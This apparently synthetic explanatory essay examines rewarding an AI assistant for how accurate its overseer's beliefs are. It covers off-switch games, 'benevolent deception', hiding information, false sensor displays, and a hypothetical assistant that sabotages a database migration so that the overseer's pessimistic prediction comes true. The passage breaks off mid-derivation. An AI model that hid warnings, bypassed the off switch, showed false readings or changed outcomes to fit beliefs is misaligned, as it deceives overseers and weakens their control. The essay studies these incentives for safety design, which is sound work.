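# Rewarding an AI for the accuracy of its overseer's beliefs, and the incentive to change the world to fit them

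## Background: how an assistant's reward can include the accuracy of a human's beliefs

An accuracy reward is a part of an AI system's reward that rises as a human's beliefs come closer to the truth. Here the human is the overseer, who supervises the system and can correct it or shut it down. The system is the assistant, an AI agent that acts on her behalf, for example by running commands on her servers or writing and deploying code. The assistant often has information that the overseer lacks, and her power to stop it is of little use when she is wrong about what it is doing or what will happen next. Rewarding the assistant for the accuracy of her beliefs gives it a reason to keep her informed. It also gives the assistant a reason to bring about whatever she already expects, because changing the facts to fit a belief also makes the belief accurate.

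### Assistance games and the off switch

Theorists often model a human and an assistant as players in an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) defines this as a game in which both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on parameters that only the human knows at the start. The parameters can represent any goal. In a coding task, they could be the tests that the finished program has to pass. The assistant must infer them from what the human does, so it can earn more reward by watching her and learning from her corrections.

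Laidlaw and colleagues built a large example in the block-building video game Minecraft. The human has one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in mind, and the assistant does not know which. In one episode the assistant built the walls too tall. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and broke the others. With a simulated human builder, the trained assistant reduced the builder's own actions from about 200 to about 158 per house, and the pair finished more of the house than the builder did alone.

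The more common way to train assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the responses that human raters prefer. A model trained this way gains when it fools the raters. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove this incentive, because the assistant's payoff depends on what the human wants and not on how she rates its work. Their argument holds for the games they define, in which the human and the assistant both see the whole state of the environment, but not for games in which the human sees only part of it.

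In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a small assistance game in which the assistant can take a fixed action, wait for the human's approval, or shut itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5 to the human, and only she knows which. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average, the same as shutting down. Waiting is worth 2.5 on average, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. An assistant that shares her payoff therefore waits. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out that this result assumes the human knows everything the assistant knows.

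Garber and colleagues drop the assumption and give an example about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that will delete the files. The code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

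| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, and the pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and asks only about modern code. The human keeps the same rule, which is the right one for modern code. The average payoff rises to 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So an assistant with the same goals as a perfectly rational human bypasses the off switch half the time, purely because each of them sees something the other does not.

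The gap in information is likely to be wide in the cases people worry about most. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI models to reveal what they have learned, describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen whatever is happening. The model's predictions then depend on the tampering, but the human judging the plan sees only the picture, so she decides whether to stop the plan based on a false belief.

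### Benevolent deception

An assistant may mislead its overseer even if it wants exactly what she wants, because it may expect her to make a mistake if she knows the truth. Suppose she stops any job as soon as she sees a warning, even a harmless one. If the assistant knows that a particular warning is harmless, and cares only about her getting the result she wants, it does best to hide the warning.

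This is called "benevolent deception", a term from research on interface design. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, use it for deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer, and they argue that designers already practise it and ought to study it openly. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems had learned to deceive, counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in people and those beliefs help to promote some outcome that the system's training favours. On that definition, a system can deceive even if causing false beliefs is not its goal.

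*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder case with exact numbers. A human is about to run a command and must choose between two flags. The worse flag is worth 0 to her, and the better flag is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which reveals which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, which reveals only which is better. The paper assumes she follows a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which she sometimes picks the worse flag, but less often the larger the difference she sees between the two.

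With the summary, she always compares an expected 4 with 0 and picks correctly about 98% of the time. With the full manual page, she compares 7 with 0 half the time and almost never errs, but the other half she compares 1 with 0 and picks wrongly about 27% of the time. In their setting, the averages are about 3.93 for the summary and 3.86 for the full page, a small difference in favour of telling her less.

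The assistant in that example withholds information but doesn't plant a false belief. Garber and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering a human with a different weakness, who decides based only on her own observations and ignores what she could infer from the assistant's choice to consult her. Giving this human more information can lower their shared payoff, so an assistant with some control over what she sees could do better by showing her less.

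Even when the overseer does end up better off, managing her beliefs is a problem because it relies on the assistant's judgement of what is better for her, and she is there to check that judgement. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff function in a model of this kind may not capture everything a person cares about, so behaviour that maximises it can still be unwelcome to her. An assistant that has misread her goals and manages her beliefs will also tend to hide the evidence that would have led her to correct it. Her true beliefs have value even when a false one would have served her better. A reward that counts only the task gives them no value of their own, and the accuracy reward is an attempt to add that value.

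### The reward

Armstrong proposed rewarding an AI for human understanding on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Armstrong (2017), in *Understanding the important facts*, refers to a partial design for motivating an AI to improve what people understand, though the post contains no formula. A simple one is

R = T − λ · Σᵢ (bᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here R is the assistant's total reward, and T is the task reward, which it earns for doing its job. In an assistance game, the assistant shares T with the human. The sum runs over propositions, such as "the backup will finish before midnight". The overseer's credence in proposition i is bᵢ, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. If she is 70% sure that the backup will finish before midnight, her credence is 0.7. The outcome xᵢ is 1 if the proposition turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The formula uses her credence from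 before she learns the outcome, because anyone who has learned the outcome has an accurate belief about it.

The squared gap (bᵢ − xᵢ)² is the Brier loss, and lower is better. A credence of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whether the proposition is true or false. A credence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident errors produce by far the largest losses. Philosophers who study the value of accurate belief usually add a minus sign and treat the result as a score to maximise, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011).

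The last symbol, λ, is a positive number that sets how much accuracy counts relative to the task. Because the squared gap never exceeds 1, the assistant can lose at most λ over any single proposition. If λ were 0, the overseer's beliefs would matter only through what they lead her to do, and when λ is very large, the task hardly matters.

The accuracy term works as intended in the choice between the manual page and the summary. Suppose the list contains the propositions "flag 1 is the better flag" and "the better flag is worth 7". She can learn which flag is better from either page. The summary leaves her at 0.5 on how much it is worth, for a loss of 0.25, while the manual page reduces that loss to zero. The accuracy reward is therefore 0.25λ higher for the manual page, and the task reward is about 0.07 higher for the summary. For any λ above roughly 0.26, the assistant shows her the manual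 page, which leaves her better informed but, on average, very slightly worse at picking flags. The larger λ is, the more task reward the assistant will give up to make her beliefs more accurate.

The formula takes the overseer's credences as known, but in practice someone has to find out what they are. A forum post from February 2017, *True understanding comes from passing exams*, suggests an exam. One AI briefs a human, who then answers a single question drawn at random from a list too long for her to memorise the answers. The AI is rewarded if she answers correctly, so it has to give her a general understanding of the subject. A second AI, which does not know the answers, puts each question into words she can follow. Every question appears on the list along with its negation, so the AI gains nothing by telling her always to answer "no". The post suggests holding the exam as a surprise test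 after some conversations, often enough to keep the AI prepared. A right-or-wrong answer carries less information than a credence because it does not show how sure she was, but in both cases the AI's reward depends on what the human believes, regardless of what the AI said to produce that belief.

### The expected loss for one proposition

The assistant has to act before the outcome is known, so what matters to it is the loss it should expect. Take a single proposition. Let b be the overseer's credence in it and p its chance, the probability that it turns out true given what the assistant does. With probability p the proposition is true and the loss is (1 − b)². With probability 1 − p it is false and the loss is b². The rest is school algebra:

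expected loss = p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²

= b² − 2pb + p

= (b − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last line follows from adding and subtracting p². The term (b − p)² is the belief gap, which measures how far her credence is from the chance. The term p(1 − p) is the event's own uncertainty, which is zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and peaks at 0.25 when the chance is one half. An overseer who knows that a coin is fair has no belief gap about the next toss, but her expected loss is still 0.25.

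The same algebra shows why people use the squared gap. If a forecaster has credence b in an event she cannot influence and reports r, her expected loss is (r − b)² + b(1 − b). She has no control over b(1 − b), so she does best by reporting her real credence, b. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the loss were the distance between report and outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.3 by reporting 1, so she would do better to exaggerate. Under the Brier loss, she would expect to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.3 by reporting 1, so she would do better to report 0.7.

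The definition assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. This is true of a weather forecaster, but an assistant with access to the servers can affect the outcome, and the assistant receives the accuracy reward. Propriety ensures that when the outcome has probability p, the best credence for the overseer to hold is p, but it does not prevent the assistant from changing p.

Accuracy also differs from calibration. Credences are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that things a person believes to degree 0.7 happen 70% of the time. Suppose that 30% of a company's software builds fail, and that the overseer gives every build a 0.3 credence of failing. Suppose also that three in four builds are routine, with a 0.1 chance of failure, and the rest are risky, with a 0.9 chance. The overseer is calibrated, but her expected loss is 0.21 per build. If the assistant told her which kind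 each build was, her expected loss would fall to 0.09 and she would still be calibrated.

An assistant can hide information from its overseer while her beliefs stay calibrated. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the rules of the game and how the assistant chooses its actions can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant hides part of the world from her. They therefore call this hiding "observation interference" rather than "deception". For example, an overseer who knows that her assistant always hides harmless warnings can allow for this when she sees a screen with no warnings. A check of calibration alone would not detect the hiding, but the Brier loss also reflects the information she is missing.

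### Four ways to lower the loss

For one proposition the expected loss depends on two numbers, b and p, and the assistant can often influence both.

The assistant can move b to p by telling the overseer what it knows or showing her the evidence. This is informing, the behaviour the reward is meant to encourage. It closes the belief gap without changing the event's own uncertainty.

The assistant can also leave her credence b alone and steer, which means moving the chance p toward b so that events become more like what she already expects. The belief gap shrinks just as it does under informing, although she has learned nothing. Steering does not always lower the expected loss, because the loss also includes the event's own uncertainty, which depends on p. If her credence is 0.6 and the chance is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Lowering the chance to 0.6 would close the belief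 gap but raise the uncertainty term to 0.24, making the total loss higher than before.

The assistant can simplify, which means pushing the event's probability p to 0 or 1 to remove the event's own uncertainty. Simplifying alone may make the overseer less accurate, for example if she expected the event and the assistant prevents it. If the assistant also informs her of the outcome it has chosen, her expected loss falls to zero, whereas honest reporting alone can't reduce it below p(1 − p).

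None of this is sinister in itself. Acting in the world means changing the chances of things, and an assistant that makes a server more reliable is simplifying in a way most overseers would welcome. But the assistant gets the accuracy reward for changing p whether or not the change is useful to the overseer.

The remaining way to raise the reward is selection, which leaves b and p unchanged. The reward sums over a list of propositions, and the assistant may be able to influence that list. If a proposition on which she is badly wrong drops out, the total loss falls, though she is as wrong as before and the event is as likely as before. Selection can also work through the weights on the propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weighted sums in which accuracy about the fundamental constants of the universe counts for more than accuracy about the number of blades of grass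 on a lawn. Whoever sets the weights decides which mistakes reduce the reward most. Armstrong's post starts from the closely related worry that if an AI is rewarded for human understanding of many variables, most of those variables will be pointless from a human point of view. His examples are the air pressure in Antarctica, which hardly anyone needs to know, and the presence of free humans, which people would very much like to be right about.

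### The migration example

An overseer has scheduled a data migration for tonight, in which the assistant will move her company's records from an old database to a new one. The proposition is "tonight's migration will fail". Her credence in it is 0.8, perhaps because the last few migrations went badly. The assistant has checked the new system and found that the chance of failure is 0.1 if it does the work normally.

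With b = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the belief gap is (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.49 and the event's own uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the expected loss is 0.58. Averaging over the two outcomes gives the same figure. Her credence incurs a loss of 0.04 if the migration fails, which has probability 0.1, and 0.64 if it succeeds, which has probability 0.9, so the average is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58. As things stand, the assistant expects to lose 0.58λ tonight, regardless of the task reward it would get for a completed migration.

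## Why reward accurate beliefs rather than honest statements

Suppose that, before tonight's migration, the assistant truthfully tells the overseer that three of the last four migrations failed, and this raises her credence in failure from 0.8 to 0.9. The chance of failure is still 0.1, so her expected loss rises from 0.58 to 0.73. A rule that the assistant may only say true things would permit this report, but under the accuracy reward it lowers the assistant's expected reward by 0.15λ.

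A designer could aim for an assistant that makes true statements, one that gives its overseer accurate beliefs, or one that gives her the information she needs for her decision. These goals often coincide, but an assistant can achieve any one of them without the others.

*True understanding comes from passing exams* gives an example of a true statement that misleads. An AI reports, "If you implement this strategy, the incidence of cancer will go down", but omits that this is because everyone will be dead. The listener now has an accurate belief about cancer but is badly wrong about whether people will survive. If she has a credence of 0.99 that most people will be alive in ten years, and the strategy makes that false, her loss on that proposition is 0.98. The accuracy reward therefore penalises the omission, provided that someone included humanity's survival in the list of propositions to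 be scored. The post's hypothetical designers have a formal definition of "humans have cancer" but not of "humans are still alive", so their reward would not penalise the omission.

The same post points out that a true statement can also be useless because nobody understands it. Its mock example relates the ratios of several proteins to the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit. Such a sentence would satisfy a truthfulness rule, but an AI would get no accuracy reward for it because the listener's credences wouldn't change.

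Adding a ban on misleading omissions to the truthfulness rule would require most of the work that an accuracy reward does. An omission misleads only because of what the listener concludes, so anyone enforcing the ban has to work out what she will believe. The plain truthfulness rule has one advantage: a checker can compare a statement with the facts without knowing anything about the listener.

A more accurate belief can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose the overseer cancels the migration whenever she thinks failure is more likely than success, and that this is the right rule for her. If the chance of failure is 0.45 and her credence is 0.55, the belief gap (the squared difference) is only 0.01, but she wrongly cancels. If the chance is 0.1 and her credence is 0.45, the gap is about 0.12, but she correctly goes ahead.

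To reward the assistant for the user's decision directly, the assistant would need to know what she is trying to achieve. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) discusses an earlier system by Bühler and Weisswange that shows people whatever will lead them to the best action, and that system needs the user's reward function. *Assisted Perception* instead targets accurate beliefs, because an assistant can pursue them without knowing the task, and the user can then decide for herself. In oversight, rewarding decisions has a second problem, because an assistant rewarded for getting the overseer to the decision it considers right has the same motive for benevolent deception as one that shares her task reward.

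### Assistive state estimation

Reddy and colleagues built a working system, called assistive state estimation, around this target. An assistant sits between a user and her view of the world, for example between the pilot of a remote robot and the video feed. At each step, the assistant receives the real observation, estimates the state of the world, and chooses what to show the user, which may be part of the real observation or a replacement for it.

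Let p(s) be the probability the assistant gives to state s, and b(s) the probability it predicts the user will give to s after seeing what it shows her. The assistant picks the observation that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

D = Σₛ p(s) · log [p(s) / b(s)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows quickly when the user considers something unlikely that the assistant considers likely. In the migration example, the chance of failure is 0.1 and the user's credence in failure is 0.8, so the divergence is about 1.15 (using natural logarithms). If the assistant brought her credence to 0.1, the divergence would fall to zero.

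To predict b(s), the assistant needs a model of how this user turns observations into beliefs. After a practice episode, the researchers ask the user what she was trying to do, and the system computes a near-optimal way to do it. The system then assumes she acted sensibly given her beliefs, and searches for the belief-updating process that makes her recorded actions most probable. For example, if she kept turning left when the goal was on the right, the best-fitting model might be one in which she misjudged her position.

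Twelve people tried the system on four tasks. In the first two tasks the researchers specified the user's limitation in advance, and in the other two the system had to learn it.

| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant showed | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | She saw one row of pixels at a time | The most informative rows first | 74.2% accuracy, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
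| Driving game | The picture froze at regular intervals | A predicted picture of the present | "Able to keep the car on the road": 3.75 out of 7, up from 1.67 |
| Finding a goal on a grid | Her map lacked some of the objects | Distinctive objects that were on her map | "Able to infer my position": 6.83 out of 7, up from 5.50 |
| Landing a spacecraft in a game | She tended to land at an unsafe angle | An exaggerated tilt reading | "Could tell when the lander was tilted": 6.33 out of 7, up from 5.67 |

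The ratings came from the participants themselves, but measured performance also improved by statistically significant margins in all three games. Players drove better, reached the goal sooner and kept the lander more level. In the digit task the 2.5-point advantage was small, though the assistant did much better than a display that revealed the rows from top to bottom.

The grid task shows how much the user model matters. One version of the assistant assumed that users knew every object's location. It kept mentioning objects missing from their maps, and the users' ratings hardly changed. The full version learned from users' movements that they ignored those objects, and it stopped mentioning them.

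None of these results directly shows that users' beliefs became more accurate, because the researchers could not measure real users' beliefs. They could measure the beliefs of simulated users, and tested a simulated blind person who navigated one floor of a house while hearing about one object at a time. When the assistant chose the object, the typical probability she assigned to her true position rose from about 0.18 to about 0.49. She reached the goal every time, compared with 73% of the time without help.

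### The lander's false tilt reading

In the landing game, the player fires thrusters to keep a descending spacecraft level. The researchers made the craft hard to see against the background, so players relied on a separate line that indicated its tilt. The assistant could turn this line to any angle. It learned a model in which players underestimated the tilt, and it compensated by showing more tilt than there was. For example, if a player always thinks the tilt is 60% of what the line shows, the assistant displays a tilt of 6° as 10°, and the player correctly concludes that it is 6°.

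The players did better with the indicator even though it was wrong. An honesty rule would forbid the display, but an accuracy reward would encourage it, because the reward depends only on the player's belief about the tilt. *True understanding comes from passing exams* likewise raises the open question of whether an AI should allow for human biases by giving people inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression.

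The case for allowing the exaggerated line is that a signal is meant to inform someone. If a user reliably misreads the true signal, showing it to her leaves her with a false belief, and the display's accuracy does her little good. The exaggerated line also leaves the decisions to her, since the assistant does not fire the thrusters or try to talk her into firing them.

The first objection is that the assistant has to estimate the player's error from her actions, and its correction is only as good as that estimate. A player who sees the tilt correctly but reacts late acts much like one who underestimates it. The exaggerated line may help the late reactor by prompting her to act sooner, while making her belief about the tilt less accurate. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether better beliefs or some other feature of the assistance produced the gains. Practice could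 also have contributed, because the unassisted rounds in this game always came first, although the improvement appeared abruptly when the assistance began.

Users also change how they form beliefs, but the method assumes they don't once the assistance starts. If a player learns to read the line correctly while the assistant is still exaggerating its tilt, she will mistake a 6° tilt for 10°. However, the researchers report that when users did adapt, it tended to help.

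False signals also make the assistant harder to check, which is a more serious problem for oversight. The system fitted a different exaggeration to each player, so two people watching the same lander would see different readings and could not compare them. An overseer who sees only adjusted readings also has no raw evidence that could show the assistant's own estimate is wrong. The driving game had a mild version of this problem. When the screen showed the assistant's predicted pictures, players were much less likely to report that the picture was sometimes delayed (4.25 out of 7, down from 6.83), although the real feed was as intermittent as before.

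A designer could respond by scoring beliefs about the signals too. If the list included "the line shows the lander's true angle", a player with a credence of 0.95 in it would incur a loss of 0.90 whenever the assistant exaggerated. The designer could also leave the signal distorted and warn the reader, as car makers do when they engrave side mirrors with the warning that objects may be closer than they appear. The reader then has to adjust for the distortion, which a player landing a spacecraft in ten seconds may not manage.

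Although the assistant will show the user a false reading, it has almost no opportunity to change the world to fit her beliefs. Its only action is to choose what she sees. By then it has already formed its estimate p(s) from the real observation, and nothing it shows her can alter that estimate. It also can't change the state it is estimating, because that is the present state and already settled. It can therefore reduce the divergence only by moving her beliefs toward its own.

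The assistant can still influence events, because what the user sees affects what she does next. This system minimises the divergence one step at a time and gets no credit for where she goes afterwards. An assistant that planned several steps ahead might guide her through rooms with distinctive objects, where it is easier to keep her well informed. None of these limits apply to the migration assistant. It performs the migration itself, the overseer's belief is about the future, and the chance of failure depends on what the assistant decides to do. Minimising the KL divergence would not prevent it from changing the outcome to fit the overseer's belief, since moving p to b reduces the divergence to zero just as moving b to p does.

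### When an assistant that shares her goals hides information

In assistive state estimation, the assistant tries to make the human's beliefs accurate regardless of the task. Emmons and colleagues study when assistants that pursue only the task would restrict what the human sees. They define an action as interfering with observations if the assistant has an alternative that changes the world in the same way and earns the same immediate reward, but gives the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the reverse.

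Their main example concerns CUDA, a software package for running computations on graphics processors. The human asks her computer which of ten versions she can install. The assistant knows which available versions will work with her other software, but it can tell her only by removing entries from the list. Suppose that six are available and two of those will work. She picks a working version one time in three from the full list, and every time if the assistant removes the other four. Removing entries is interference, since the assistant could have shown her the whole list, yet every optimal strategy in this game requires it. She doesn't need to know that the assistant is filtering the list, because she can choose from what she sees.

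This may not count as hiding if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, because she can then learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not show her. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares the assistant's whole policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the alternatives. Under this definition, they prove that some optimal strategy always avoids interference. They also prove that the assistant never needs to interfere if it can send her messages freely, but caution that real messages take her time and that she may not understand them.

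The earlier result, that interference leaves the overseer less certain but still calibrated, also relies on her knowing the assistant's policy. The proof treats the assistant as part of the environment, like a faulty thermometer whose fault she understands. The result also holds if she only has probabilities over the policies the assistant might follow, but those probabilities must themselves be calibrated, which is a demanding condition for a person supervising a large neural network.

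The definition does not count the lander's false indicator reading as interference. Each true angle corresponds to exactly one displayed angle, so a player who knew the rule could work out the true angle, which makes the false reading as informative as a true one. The definition measures how much a well-informed reader could learn from a signal, so it does not capture what someone who takes the signal at face value will believe.

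Emmons and colleagues also describe a case in which the assistant shows her something false to learn what she wants. She is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster, both with ordinary processors (CPUs). The assistant will later have to choose between a CPU machine and a graphics (GPU) machine for her, and doesn't know which she prefers. So it displays one of the two CPU machines as a GPU machine and watches which she picks.

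With the paper's payoffs, and if either preference is equally likely, an honest display earns 1 now and 5 on average later. A false display earns about 0.5 now and 10 later, which is 4.5 more in total. If she believes the false display, she has one completely false belief about the machine, which reduces the assistant's reward by λ. The accuracy reward therefore prevents this deception only if λ is above 4.5. A better remedy is to let the assistant ask her what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive to deceive her disappears when the two can communicate freely in both directions, though they note that she would find it tiresome to be asked about every decision.

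### Whether the right task reward is enough

These results support an objection to having an accuracy term at all. If the assistant has the right task reward, it already has a reason to tell the overseer what she needs to know, because she will then make better decisions. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where someone has turned off logging. The installation works half the time. The overseer can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing for 0. Without a log, she should do nothing. With a log, she runs the experiment only when it will work, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging back on, which reveals its own failures, even though it isn't rewarded for the accuracy of her beliefs.

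The example generalises. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has no information that the human lacks, some optimal strategy never involves an interfering action. An advocate of the task reward can add that an accuracy term only distorts this good behaviour, because it would reward the assistant for explaining details that don't affect any decision, and each explanation takes up the human's attention.

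These proofs, however, assume a human who makes the best use of whatever she sees. In the choice between the manual page and the summary, the assistant could have shown her everything it knew, but it did better by showing her less. This incentive to show less is not limited to people who choose very badly. In fact, for someone a tenth as sensitive as she is to the difference in value, the manual page does better, giving about 2.60 on average against about 2.39 for the summary.

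Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products with an assistant's help. The human saw one component of each product's value, and the assistant saw the other for two of the products. When her choices were close to random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for her. That may be acceptable for shopping. But if an overseer is choosing whether to let the assistant continue, the same tactic takes the decision away from her because she is an unreliable judge, and the assistant gets a higher task reward for doing it.

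The accuracy term is most useful with humans who reason imperfectly, which includes every actual overseer, but the incentive it creates to send false signals is also strongest with them. A perfect reasoner who gets the true tilt reading believes it, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating the tilt. The incentive appears only when the human misreads true signals in a way that the assistant can predict. A designer who wants the benefit without the false signals needs a truthfulness rule as well as the accuracy reward, so that the assistant looks for the true message that will leave the human best informed. In the landing game, this would mean giving up some accuracy whenever no true display corrected the player's error.

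### Estimating the overseer's beliefs

To find out b, someone could ask the overseer how likely she thinks something is, or set an exam like the one described earlier. But she has limited time for questions, and an assistant's work affects thousands of things she may have a view on, so someone has to infer her beliefs about most of them from what she does.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, present a theory of how to represent such beliefs. They use it to interpret human feedback, not to score accuracy, but both tasks need a model of what the human thinks the AI did. They cite the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle it looked like a grasp. If the developers know that an evaluator believed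 the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her approval as approval of grasping and avoid rewarding the AI for only appearing to grasp it.

In their model, the human describes behaviour in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. Each feature has a true value, and the human has a belief about that value. Her rating is the sum of the values she believes, each multiplied by how much she cares about that feature. Suppose she gives +2 for valid code and −5 for a vulnerability. If she fails to notice a vulnerability in a valid program, she rates it +2. Developers who assume that she saw the flaw, and who know from other programs that validity is worth +2, will conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

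Developers who know what she believed will see that this rating contains no information about how she values vulnerabilities. If she noticed none in the other programs either, her ratings are compatible with any weight on that feature, including a positive one. Lang and Forré call this remaining freedom in the weights the ambiguity. One more rating is enough to remove it here. If she recognises the vulnerability in another valid program and rates that program −3, the developers can infer the weight of −5, even though she is still mistaken about the first program.

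All of this requires a correct model of her beliefs, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They show that a broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings leave no ambiguity within it. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, and leave testing to future work.

Researchers have made some progress in simulation at inferring beliefs from behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user with an unreliable memory. She sees an object in one room of a maze and has to walk to the matching object elsewhere, but she may forget what she saw at any step. The system uses only her movements to estimate how quickly she forgets and what she currently believes. Forgetting rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the average error was below 0.01 after 100 steps. Early on,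 the system could not always distinguish a rate of 0.4 from 0.6, because both can lead to the same movements. The simulated users also forgot in exactly the way the system assumed, which real people are unlikely to do.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could remind the user of the object or, for a larger penalty, tell her which way to go. It earned its reward when she reached the goal, regardless of what she believed. It mostly left users with good memories alone, gave more reminders to those with moderate memories, and gave directions to those who forgot almost at once. Directions get someone to the goal whether or not she knows why she is going there, so the assistant had no reason to prefer informing these users.

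Each of these methods needs information that an overseer's assistant may lack. Reddy and colleagues ask the user what her goal was so that they can infer her beliefs from her actions. Lang and Forré need to know her beliefs to infer her values from her ratings. If both her beliefs and her values are unknown, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Suppose the overseer cancels tonight's migration, and a success would be worth 1 to her. She may have a credence of 0.8 in failure and value a failure at −1, or have a credence of 0.2 and value a failure at −10. If the actual chance of failure is 0.1, the belief gap is 0.49 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so the assistant's reward depends heavily on which explanation the estimator adopts.

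The assistant therefore should not control the estimate of the user's beliefs. In assistive state estimation, the assistant's objective uses its own predictions of what the user will believe. This is safe only because a separate step fits the user model to her recorded actions and ignores the divergence. An assistant that could adjust the model to raise its reward would choose one in which she already believes the truth.

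## Making the overseer's expectations come true

Suppose a separate system correctly estimates the overseer's credences, and the assistant cannot interfere with the estimate. The assistant can still raise its accuracy reward without telling her anything, by steering events toward what she already expects. For example, she might have a credence of 0.8 that tonight's migration will fail, when the assistant knows the chance is only 0.1. The assistant could make her belief more accurate by showing her its test results, or by damaging the migration so that it fails as she expects.

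The same choice exists wherever accuracy is scored. If a climate model predicts too much warming, its developers can revise the model, or humanity can emit enough carbon to make the prediction right. Sharadin uses this example in *Predicting and Preferring* to show that a measure of accuracy doesn't depend on how the accuracy came about. Climate models cannot emit carbon, so Sharadin worries more about models whose predictions change people. A music service that predicts someone will like a song may play it to her until she does. The migration assistant can make its overseer's expectations come true more directly, because it runs commands on the servers itself.

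### The shopping list and the detective's record

Philosophers describe the difference between informing and steering in terms of direction of fit, which is whether a mismatch between mind and world should be fixed by changing the mind or by changing the world. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in the shop, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

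The detective could also make her record correct by swapping the man's margarine for butter while he isn't looking. She would then be using the record as a shopping list. A steering assistant uses its overseer's beliefs in the same way, by changing the world to match them.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that the metaphor cannot define beliefs and desires. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, use Anscombe's story to explain what makes beliefs and actions good, not to define beliefs and desires. On their account, a belief is good to the extent that it matches the world, and an action is good to the extent that it makes the world match what the agent wants. Their most extreme example is a God who believes there is light when there is none, and whose belief then makes light appear. The belief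 becomes accurate once there is light, but its power to produce the light adds nothing to its value as a belief.

Konek and Levinstein are answering the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had described people who can change the facts by choosing what to believe. In one of her cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it always equals his credence that he will. If his credence is 0.6, so is his chance, and his expected Brier loss is 0.24. As a state of mind, a credence of 0.6 is faultless because it matches the chance exactly, and the same goes for any other credence he might have. As an act, adopting a credence of 0.6 is worse than adopting 0 or 1, because either extreme settles the outcome and reduces the loss to zero. If Bob cared only about accuracy, he would be just as content to talk himself into certain failure as into certain success. (In another of Greaves's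 cases, a walker gains accuracy about ten other matters by denying what is in front of her.)

Konek and Levinstein hold that only the judgement of the state bears on whether Bob's belief is rational. They treat adopting a belief for its effects as a practical choice, like building the Large Hadron Collider or reading a sister's diary, either of which might also make someone's beliefs more accurate. In their analogy, a man who wants his gift to match his partner's desires could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The gift would match perfectly, but he was supposed to choose one that fit the desires she already had.

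This answer is available to someone who only judges beliefs, but not to a designer who rewards an assistant for their accuracy. The assistant's reward for each action depends on how accurate the overseer's beliefs are afterwards. Accuracy therefore becomes a goal for the assistant, which it can pursue by any means that works, including changing the world to fit the beliefs. The overseer's belief about the migration is supposed to match the facts, like the detective's record, but the assistant has a reason to treat it as a list of things to bring about.

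### Why the assistant pushes events to certainty

One might expect a steering assistant to raise the chance of failure to 0.8, so that it matches her credence, and then stop. The algebra gives a different answer. Keep her credence b fixed and collect the terms that contain the chance p:

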